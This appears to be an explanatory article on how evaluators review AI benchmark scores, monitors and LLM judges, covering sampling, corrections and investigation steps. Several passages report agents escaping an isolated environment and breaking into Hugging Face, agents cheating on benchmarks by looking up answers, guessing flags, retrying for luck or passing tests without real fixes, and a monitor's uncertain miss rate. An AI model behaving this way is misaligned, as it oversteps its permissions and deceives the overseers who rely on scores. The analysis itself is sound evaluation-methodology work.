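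Too many alerts also make each review worse. People tend to respond more slowly or less carefully as alerts pile up, especially when most of them are false, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose a monitor sends a team 40 alerts a day, 8 of them about real problems, and the team recognises 80% of those, or 6.4 a day. A more sensitive setting sends 200 alerts a day, 10 of them about real problems. With only a fifth of the time for each alert, the team might recognise 40% of the real problems, or 4 a day, even though the monitor flagged more of them.

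OpenAI's monitoring system reduces the number of alerts in stages. OpenAI says small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning before people get involved. The company estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The stages can also discard real problems. If each of three stages passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, and their misses are independent, about 86% will reach a person.

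When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they follow this rule, their uncertainty may cause an unnecessary pause but not a missed attack. When false alarms are common, however, the rule interrupts a lot of harmless work, and staff may start clearing alerts too quickly.

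Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it expanded the system. Neither result shows how many false alerts staff had to handle.

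### Changing a threshold after a result

People are most tempted to change a threshold when it is inconvenient. Suppose a developer decides to send experts any score above 50% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 53%. The team notices that a few tasks were easier than intended and raises the threshold to 55%. It may be right about the tasks, but if it does this every time a score is slightly too high, its real threshold is 55%. The team should send the score to review under the old threshold and let the experts decide whether the easy tasks explain it. Any new threshold can apply from the next model.

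Some changes made after seeing a result are justified. The laboratory with the electrolyte problem changed its limits after seeing results, but it had found a specific cause, was still testing the system, and made the limits stricter. A change that lets a doubtful score through needs more scrutiny. It helps to ask whether the team would have looked for easy tasks if the model had scored 47%.

A developer can also lower its requirements openly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a leader of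 the work took personal responsibility for the change and argued that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety efforts.

Google drew less attention to version 3.1. According to the outside analysis, it was the only version without a press release, although Google DeepMind added a section about it to the blog post on the previous version. Publishing a change lets outsiders compare the old and new versions, which they can't do when a team moves a limit in an internal spreadsheet. A published change can still be a bad one, and GovAI is concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

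### Losses that are hard to price

The cost rule requires a figure for *L*, and for the worst outcomes any figure is a guess. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With a loss of $200 billion and *f* = 0, a $6,000 review would be worth its cost if the chance of a fault were above one in 27 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so in practice every such score would go to review.

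This calculation assumes that acting on a faulty score always leads to disaster. If it did so only once in 10,000 times, *L* would be $20 million. If that guess could be off by a factor of 100 either way, *L* could be anywhere from $200,000 to $2 billion.

Even a range this wide can be enough to decide whether to send a score to review, because the evaluator only needs to know whether *L* is above the break-even point. For a normal-looking score and experts who never overturn sound ones, that point was $102,000, which is below the whole range, so the review pays. If the experts overturn 5% of sound scores, the break-even point also depends on *M*. For a reassuring safety score, *M* is mostly the cost of delaying a release, which is much easier to estimate than the cost of a disaster. If the delay costs $100,000, the break-even point is about $181,000, still below the whole range, and the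 review pays. If the delay costs $1 million, the break-even point is about $890,000, which is within the range, so the evaluator has to narrow down *L* or find more accurate experts.

When an organisation cannot give even a rough range, it can make reviews compulsory at set points, whatever the scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves between any of three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of the most capable models with reinforcement learning. Compulsory reviews cover normal-looking scores as well as surprising ones, but they take up expert time on every model and prevent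 little harm if reviewers seldom find faults.

For Critical capabilities, OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further and requires a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached it, OpenAI was still planning the update. Some training and testing of Astra was continuing under the company's strictest security rules. A threshold is much less useful if the organisation has not decided what to do when a model may have crossed it.

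### What a written policy has to contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. A policy for reviewing ordinary scores can fit on one page. It has to name an expected range, an owner, a deadline, who has the power to halt, and a record. For the coding benchmark of 200 tasks with an expected score of about 68%, the page might contain this:

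| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | 61% to 75% overall, with separate ranges for Python and Java, on a named scaffold and token budget. Any score outside a range goes to review. |
| Owner | The head of evaluation, who does not report to the product team, or a named deputy. |
| Deadline | Five working days. If the review is not finished by then, the company leaves the score out of its decision. |
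| Power to halt | The owner can stop the release or purchase without anyone else's approval. |
| Record | The range and its date, the score, the reviewer's findings, the decision, and any change to the range with the name of the person who approved it. |

The range needs a clear scope because one organisation may have several policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the European Union's AI Act, and its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. Staff who receive a worrying score need to know which policy applies to it. The page should also give different thresholds for decisions with very different stakes.

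The owner should be able to act on what the review finds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who know most about a result therefore cannot block a release. This may be reasonable when a decision involves much more than one score, but the policy should then require leadership to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

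A deadline works only if the policy also specifies what happens when it passes. For a live system, the organisation must also be able to stop it quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the service OpenAI uses to stop research jobs. Each job that uses agents needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that it is safe. After an instruction to stop, a job can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests. The 35 seconds begin only once a monitor or a person triggers the stop, so an owner who is slow or hesitant to decide can still cause most of the delay.

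OpenAI also commits to documenting the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. These records let others check whether the company followed its policy, and they provide data for better estimates of *p*. They should include reviews that found no fault, because an organisation that keeps only the reviews that found one will overestimate how often scores are wrong and send too many to its experts.

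## Checking a random sample of scores that look normal

In the Bayes example, 70 of the 100 faulty runs had normal-looking scores, so a review threshold would not send them to review. Reviewing a random sample of runs with normal-looking scores finds some of these faults and gives an estimate of how common they are.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a review like this at their own company, which makes a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate that decided whether each test conversation passed failed none in a batch of 100, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. In some conversations, for example, the chatbot mishandled the customer's confirmation of an order or lost track of what was in the basket.

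The gate checked only that the chatbot responded and met a few fixed rules. A separate LLM judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it recorded a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected these notes to the gate, which passed all 220. A perfect pass rate looks normal to a company that expects its product to work, so a review of only surprising scores would have missed these problems.

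### When people check only unwelcome results

Checking only the results that people dislike can make the record less accurate than checking nothing. Suppose an agent's true score is 60%, but one run in five has a fault that adds 10 points and another one in five has a fault that subtracts 10. With no checks, the errors cancel out and the average is 60%. If the developer investigates and corrects every low score but accepts every high one, the average rises to 62%, even though each correction was right.

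The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known account of this problem in a 1974 speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops, and his answer was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the one before. Physicists looked harder for mistakes when their value was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

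The published values fit this story only loosely. Millikan's 1913 figure was 4.774 in the units of the time, about 0.6% below the modern 4.803. A standard review of physical constants in 1929 recommended 4.770, which is lower than Millikan's value rather than higher. The accepted figure rose within about a decade of that review, after X-ray measurements gave results near 4.80 and new work on the viscosity of air explained the difference. Feynman may still have been right about how individual physicists treated their results, but we can't tell from the published figures. The wrong value lasted for years, until physicists used a method that did not share the fault in Millikan's.

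Physicists have since developed a remedy called blind analysis, which hides the result from researchers while they check their data, so that they cannot favour a particular answer. Software disguises the result, for example by adding a secret number to it or swapping the labels on the data. The researchers reveal the true result only after they have looked for errors and decided what to exclude. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended the method to other sciences.

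An organisation that evaluates AI models could use software to replace the models' names with codes and hide their total scores while staff read transcripts, repair graders and remove broken tasks. This blinding works less well when staff can recognise a model by its writing style. It also does not reveal faults that nobody looks for, so the organisation still has to choose which transcripts to read.

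### How many transcripts to check

A random sample can put an upper limit on how common a fault is. Let *r* be the share of transcripts with the fault and *s* the checker's sensitivity. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript has the fault and the checker notices it is *r* × *s*. If the transcripts are independent, the chance that the checker finds no faults in *n* of them is (1 − *r* × *s*)ⁿ.

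To show that the fault rate is below 5%, set *r* to 0.05 and increase *n* until this chance falls to 0.05. A clean sample would then be unlikely if the fault rate were 5%, and even less likely if it were higher. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The same calculation works for other limits:

| Fault rate to rule out | Perfect checker | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
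|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) recommends about 75 transcripts for human checkers and about 120 for scanners, assuming that people catch 80% of faults and scanners 50%. Its sample sizes for a limit of 2.5% are too low. It gives 99 transcripts for a perfect checker and 199 for one that catches 50% of faults, but the formula gives those numbers for a limit of 3%.

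The sensitivity is often a guess, and a wrong guess greatly changes the number of transcripts needed. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested caught between 17% and 93% of faults, depending on the kind of fault and the model. At 17% sensitivity, ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes 351 transcripts. Measuring sensitivity is even harder, because only faulty transcripts can show how often a scanner catches faults. The researchers suggest using about 100 confirmed faults, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten is faulty.

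The formula also assumes that someone verifies every suspected fault, so that false alarms do not count. With a sensitivity of 80%, one confirmed fault in a sample of 75 raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. An evaluator who wants to estimate the rate, rather than rule out a high one, needs about 200 transcripts, which give a margin of error of less than 5 percentage points if the rate is below 10%.

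Attempts at the same task are not independent when the fault is in the task. If the 75 transcripts are five attempts at each of 15 tasks, and a broken test affects all five attempts at a task, the evaluator has checked only 15 tasks. Even a perfect checker could then only rule out a fault rate above 18%. Drawing the tasks at random first and reading one attempt at each is better.

Some faults leave no trace in a transcript, so the sensitivity to them is close to zero however many transcripts the evaluator reads. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents the solutions to tasks, the transcripts rarely made clear that the agents had them. Many agents did the work anyway, and some still failed.

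### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If experts have marked some of the same answers as an LLM judge, the evaluator can use the judge's error rates to correct its pass rate. Here sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge passes some correct answers and, by mistake, some wrong ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

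Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 40% of answers. The corrected rate is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 28.6%. If 286 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes 257 of them and 143 of the 714 wrong ones. That makes 400, which matches the 40% pass rate.

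The correction removes a bias but adds uncertainty, because the evaluator only has estimates of the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives the corrected rate a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and proposes a way to divide the expert labels between correct and wrong answers to make the interval as narrow as possible. In the example, most answers are wrong, so errors in the specificity estimate matter most and more of the labels should go to wrong answers.

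Another way to include this uncertainty is to repeat the calculation with slightly different inputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of papers and with error rates drawn from the plausible range. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

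The formula becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the interval can become very wide. If the two add up to 1.1, a 1-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 10 points. The ordering chatbot's gate is the extreme case because it passed every conversation, good or defective. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 100% and its estimated specificity is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true defect rate from a gate that flags no defects.

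Too few labels can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether items that language models recommend exist in a shop's or website's catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers estimated the judge's specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The judge was also wrong more often about the labelled Amazon products (21.8%) than about the labelled films (2.3%).

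### Combining a few expert labels with many automated marks

Newer methods use the expert labels to correct the judge's pass rate. In the simplest version, the evaluator adjusts the judge's pass rate on all the answers by the average difference between experts and judge on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 40% overall, and on 100 labelled answers the experts pass 29 and the judge 41, the difference is 12 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 40 − 12, or 28%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out a more general version of this calculation.

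A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge more or less weight depending on how well it tracks the experts. If the judge is useless, its weight falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the expert labels alone. The table compares the methods for the judge above, which has marked 2,000 answers. Experts have also marked another 100 answers drawn at random from the same run, and the true rate is 28.6%:

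| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 40.0% | ±2.1 points |
| 100 expert labels alone | 28.6% | ±8.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 28.6% | ±10.9 points |
| PPI++ | 28.6% | ±6.9 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin, but it is the only one that is wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, so an evaluator with fresh expert labels from the same run should prefer PPI++.

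The older correction is useful when the labels come from earlier evaluations. If experts have already marked 1,000 such answers, with the same mix of correct and wrong ones, its margin falls to about 4.5 points with no new expert work. This assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new model's answers as on the old ones. PPI++ avoids that assumption by using new labels for every model. A new model may write more persuasive wrong answers than earlier models did, so it is worth marking at least a few dozen of its answers to check whether the old error rates still hold.

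Whichever method the evaluator uses, the experts should not see the judge's verdict before they mark an answer. The labelling form in the catalogue study showed the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the experts' labels towards it. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and the correction is too small.

### A review policy in use

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (October 2026) describes how NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat used random checks when they translated English benchmarks into Indian languages. A language model scored each translation, with a pass mark of 98. In the first round, 89.8% passed. Software corrected the rest, and 48.5% of those then passed. Native speakers reviewed every translation that still failed and a random 20% of those that had passed.

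The reviewers judged only 73.1% of the accepted translations valid, so the automated check had wrongly accepted about 27% of them. The check was also sometimes too strict, since only 54.8% of the translations that failed twice needed changes.

The random sample was worth reviewing because, at these rates, reviewing only the low scores would have missed roughly nine-tenths of the problems. Out of 1,000 translations, about 947 would pass and 53 would fail twice. Reviewing the 53 would find about 29 that needed changes. About 255 of the 947 would be invalid, and a 20% sample would find about 51 of them, leaving about 204 in the benchmark.

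This calculation may overstate the problem. The paper's text describes a sample drawn from all the translations that passed, but a diagram caption describes 20% of the *corrected* translations that passed. Those had already failed once, so they were probably worse than average. If the reviewers sampled only the corrected translations, the error rate for the other accepted translations is unknown.

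The results also varied by language. Native speakers judged 95.9% of the reviewed Nepali translations valid, but only 49.2% of the Urdu and 46.6% of the Tamil ones. The 20% sample may be enough for Nepali, but where about half the reviewed translations are invalid, people should read every translation in that language, or the developer should leave the language out of its scores until the translations are better.

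### What a monitor may have missed

Checks on monitors need the same kind of sample. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that make other models safer, and scored each method on benchmarks. The agents had an incentive to cheat, so a monitor searched the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 read each transcript in parts and rated how suspicious each part was from 1 to 5. If any part scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole transcript.

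The monitor found cheating in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had re-run the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method the researchers reported as the best for its problem. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. It adds that this may not be true of future models.

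This is a sensible reason but not a measurement. The 2.4% is the share of transcripts in which the monitor found cheating, and the true share depends on what it missed among the other 1,562. Chen and colleagues report no results from reading a sample of those. The table shows what a random sample could establish if people read the transcripts, caught 80% of the cheating and found no new cases:

| Unflagged transcripts read | Missed cases there could still be | Monitor's sensitivity is at least |
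|---|---|---|
| 75 | about 76 | 34% |
| 150 | about 39 | 50% |
| 600 | about 10 | 80% |

The usual sample of 75 would be far too small here. It could rule out a miss rate of 5%, but 5% of 1,562 is twice the number of cases the monitor found. When a problem is rare, even a low miss rate can mean that the monitor misses most cases.

Reading 600 long transcripts would take a lot of time, but the researchers could start with the ten methods they reported as best, one for each safety problem, because undetected cheating there would directly affect the conclusions. They could also plant transcripts that contain known cheating and count how many the monitor flags. This takes less work, but it may overstate the monitor's sensitivity. When Mohl and colleagues instructed models to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners almost always flagged them, but real agents seldom reveal this so openly.

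A reviewer can also find more faults by looking where they are likely. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 potentially harmful prompts to two small models and marked each response as safe or unsafe. Many prompts that produced only safe responses in five attempts produced an unsafe one within 150 attempts:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
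|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 attempts | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed within 150 attempts | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Share of these failures found by retesting the riskiest 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Checking a random 10% of the prompts would have found about 10% of the hidden failures. The researchers instead picked the riskiest prompts, using a model that had learned from the first five attempts which kinds of prompt failed. The counts are uncertain because an LLM judge marked the responses. One of the researchers marked 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and rated as safe about a fifth of the responses the judge had called unsafe. One such mistake in a prompt's 150 attempts is enough for the prompt to count as a failure.

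A targeted search cannot replace the random sample, because it finds faults at a higher rate than they occur overall and misses kinds of fault that nobody has seen before. An organisation can do both if it keeps the results separate. With time for 100 reviews, it might review 75 cases picked at random to estimate the fault rate, and 25 others that look most doubtful.

Few organisations seem to collect such figures, even in professions with long experience of checking. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, reported on how the country's six largest audit firms use automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected the quality of their audits. The firms therefore had no systematic evidence of whether the tools made audits better or worse. They could get some by having experienced auditors redo a random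 sample of the work the tools had passed, without seeing the tools' results.

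## Investigating a surprising score

When a score falls outside its expected range, the cause may be the system, the test or chance. A reviewer can usually find out which by working through ten steps. The order matters because some evidence is easy to lose, and because the early steps cost much less than reading transcripts:

1. Hold the decision that depends on the score.
2. Preserve the run, including the set-up and the grader's decisions.
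3. Repeat the run without changing anything.
4. Check the configuration and the grader.
5. Compare the results task by task with those of other systems.
6. Read transcripts of both passes and failures.
7. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
8. Test it on transcripts that nobody has read yet.
9. Rescore the run if the hypothesis holds.
10. Report the original and the corrected figure, with the reason for the difference.

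### Holding, preserving and repeating

Holding the decision means nobody releases, buys or sanctions anything because of the score until the review ends. If the score is welcome, the hold should also cover announcements, since a reviewer will find it harder to overturn a result the company has already published.

Besides the transcripts and the grader's decisions, the reviewer should save everything the agent received before it started. Kirgis and colleagues note that these inputs can be hard to reconstruct later because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. Although Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their Cybench analysis, the reviewer should also keep attempts that crashed, because the fault that caused the crashes may have lowered the score.

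Repeating the run shows how much of the surprise was luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for the same benchmark that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Checking a score that is 20 points outside its expected range takes far fewer runs.

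The original run should not count towards the new average, because the reviewer is repeating it for being extreme and luck probably explains part of the result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found this effect in individual tasks, where a recorded pass tended to be followed by worse results on repeats and a recorded failure by better ones. In five repeats of 87 tasks, an agent using Claude Sonnet solved 24 tasks (28%) at least once but only 12 (14%) every time, and its average was 19%. Any of these percentages could be reported as its score, so a reviewer who finds a surprising score should check that the expected range was calculated the same way.

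### Checking the set-up and the grader

If the score is still surprising after the repeats, the reviewer compares the actual set-up with the one in the prediction, including the model version, tools, token budget and internet access. Evaluators can differ on these points without knowing it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had published, as it explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

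A reviewer can quickly test a grader by giving it answers whose correct marks are already known. The grader should pass the benchmark's reference solution and fail an empty answer. The empty answer is worth testing even though the check seems trivial. Sayash Kapoor mentions in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that tau-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that includes the airline tasks, once counted empty responses as successes.

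Kapoor mainly discusses a score that was too low because of both the set-up and the grader. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, Kapoor's team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with the same scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the team, then told them that Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code, the model developer's own scaffold. The team spent three days checking his results.

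With Claude Code, the score rose to 78% before anyone corrected the grading. Switching to Claude Code also helped Sonnet 4 (from 33% to 47%) and Sonnet 4.5 (from 44% to 62%), but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower. Kapoor is unsure why. The newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in the old scaffold may hold back more capable models.

The team then found grading errors. When it built the benchmark, it had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval around the three results. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Some task descriptions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team regraded Opus 4.5's answers to 8 tasks as correct and removed another task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The score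 rose from 78% to 95%.

These errors, like wrong answer keys, mattered less when the best agents scored only about 20%. Kapoor concludes that automated grading worked up to about 80%, but the last 20% needed manual checks.

He describes manual checks only of rejected answers, which can raise a score but not lower it. Mohl and colleagues later found that tasks in the easy and medium versions of CORE-Bench often exposed the answer in the plotting code or the results files. Opus 4.5's score comes from the hard version, so this finding does not show that 95% is too high.

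### From transcripts to a tested explanation

Reviewers can compare results task by task to decide which transcripts to read first. If a high score comes from tasks solved in very few steps, the agent may have found a shortcut. If an agent solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, the easy ones may be broken. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading transcripts of attempts that ended near a token or step limit, and of tasks where repeated attempts had different results. They advise reading some transcripts in full, though the start and end may be enough for others.

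Agents can fail a task for very different reasons and get the same score. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 attempts at 71 computer security puzzles by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required a call in every turn. The pass rate counted all of these as failures to solve the puzzle.

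After reading a few transcripts, the reviewer needs a hypothesis specific enough to test. In the Cybench evaluation, Dubois and colleagues suspected that refusals had lowered the score. They first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models also refused in many other words, and some avoided the task without saying so. They then wrote a scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. They ran it on whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

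The transcripts that suggested the hypothesis cannot also confirm it. Suppose a reviewer predicted a score of about 60%, got 38%, and suspects refusals. In 100 transcripts that nobody had read, people who do not know the hypothesis find these results:

| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refused a step | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Agent did not refuse | 35 | 35 | 50% |

Attempts with refusals were one-fifth as likely to pass, so the hypothesis has some support. But even if those 30 attempts had passed at the same rate as the others, the score would have been only 50%. Refusals therefore explain at most about half of the gap, unless the agent mainly refused tasks it would otherwise have found easy. The reviewer could test this directly by changing the instructions so that the agent no longer refuses and rerunning the same tasks.

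### Four principles and the airline tasks

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for this kind of analysis. The first is to decide whether to test what the score implies about ability, about usefulness or about safety, because that choice determines how much evidence the reviewer needs. A few confirmed cases of an agent deleting a database are enough to show a danger, but estimating how much a fault changed the score requires controlling both false positives and false negatives.

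The second principle is to check that the record contains the information needed to answer the question. For example, nobody can decide whether an agent cheated without seeing its instructions. The third is to write a rubric, refine it on example transcripts, and compare its labels with human labels on held-out transcripts. The fourth is to measure how the labels relate to the results, as in the table of refusals. If all the cheating occurs in failed attempts, it has not inflated the score.

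The researchers applied these principles to tau-Bench Airline, using results from 13 models. They measured reliability as the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in all five attempts. They became suspicious because the agents' combined pass rate on some tasks was below 5%, and because the more capable agents failed some tasks relatively more often than the weaker ones.

They used these patterns to write a rubric for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a failed attempt, the judge checked whether the agent had followed the airline's policy and reasonably done what the customer asked. If the agent had done both, the judge looked for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or database, or for instructions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. The judge flagged the task only if one of these problems best explained the failure, and it had to cite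 evidence from the transcript.

People then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a customer whose name did not match the records. GPT-5 had flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25, and Sonnet had flagged 33, including 24. Relying on either judge alone would have removed 9 to 12 sound tasks but missed only one or two faulty ones. Sonnet also flagged all 24 tasks that an Amazon team had separately identified as faulty, although the two human teams agreed on only 20 faulty tasks.

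When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks from the original 50, average reliability rose from 20.8% (10.4 tasks) to 40.0% (10 tasks). The agents had almost never completed the faulty tasks reliably, so removing them halved the number of tasks but barely changed the number of successes. Removing 25 sound but very difficult tasks would have had the same effect, so it was important for people to confirm each fault. The rubric covered only failed attempts, so it could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not ones that were too easy.

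A corrected score may still be a poor guide to real use. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar reliability scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Searching for cheating with several reviewers

A rare fault may not appear in the transcripts that a person has time to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that uses three different reviewer models to search every transcript. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric listing known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count as cheating. An "other" category covers new methods.

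Each reviewer model gives every suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10, justifies it, lists the numbers of the relevant messages and notes whether the cheating led directly to the pass. The software averages the three reviewers' confidences, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also hide a correct warning. If one reviewer gives 9 and the others give 3 and 2, the average is 4.7, which is below the cutoff.

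CAISI began developing the rubric by having the reviewer models flag too much, such as every internet search. People then checked the flags and narrowed the rules. This order is sensible because staff can see and remove false alarms, but they never see the cases that a rule misses when it is too narrow. Disagreements between the models helped to identify unclear rules. Giving the models the intended solutions made them much more reliable on security puzzles, where the string a solver must find can be hidden in many legitimate places.

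People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. On two of the benchmarks there were few:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the flag or a solution online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Copied from a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Wrote code that passed the tests but did not properly fix the fault | o4-mini: 5 |

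On a third benchmark, CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a particular software vulnerability, and several models found ways around this. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to send a server a specially written request that would trap it in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader passed the attempt because the server stopped responding.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. These attempts do not affect the score, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent with real work. CAISI also found that some of its own instructions were at fault. It had not told agents not to look up Cybench solutions online, so an agent that did so broke no stated rule, even though its score was no longer an accurate measure of its ability.

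### How accurate scanners are

Mohl and colleagues tested scanners for four kinds of fault: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear requirements for the answer's format. Each scanner rated a transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear fault that affects the result), and a rating of 2 or more counted as a flag. The researchers ran every scanner with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

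Five people labelled transcripts using the same scale, 770 during scanner development and 742 in the final test. Because faults were rare, the researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each fault, then weighted the results to match the full set. In the final test, the graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

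The table shows each scanner's sensitivity and its precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). It is 1 for a perfect scanner and low if either figure is low.

| Fault | Model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
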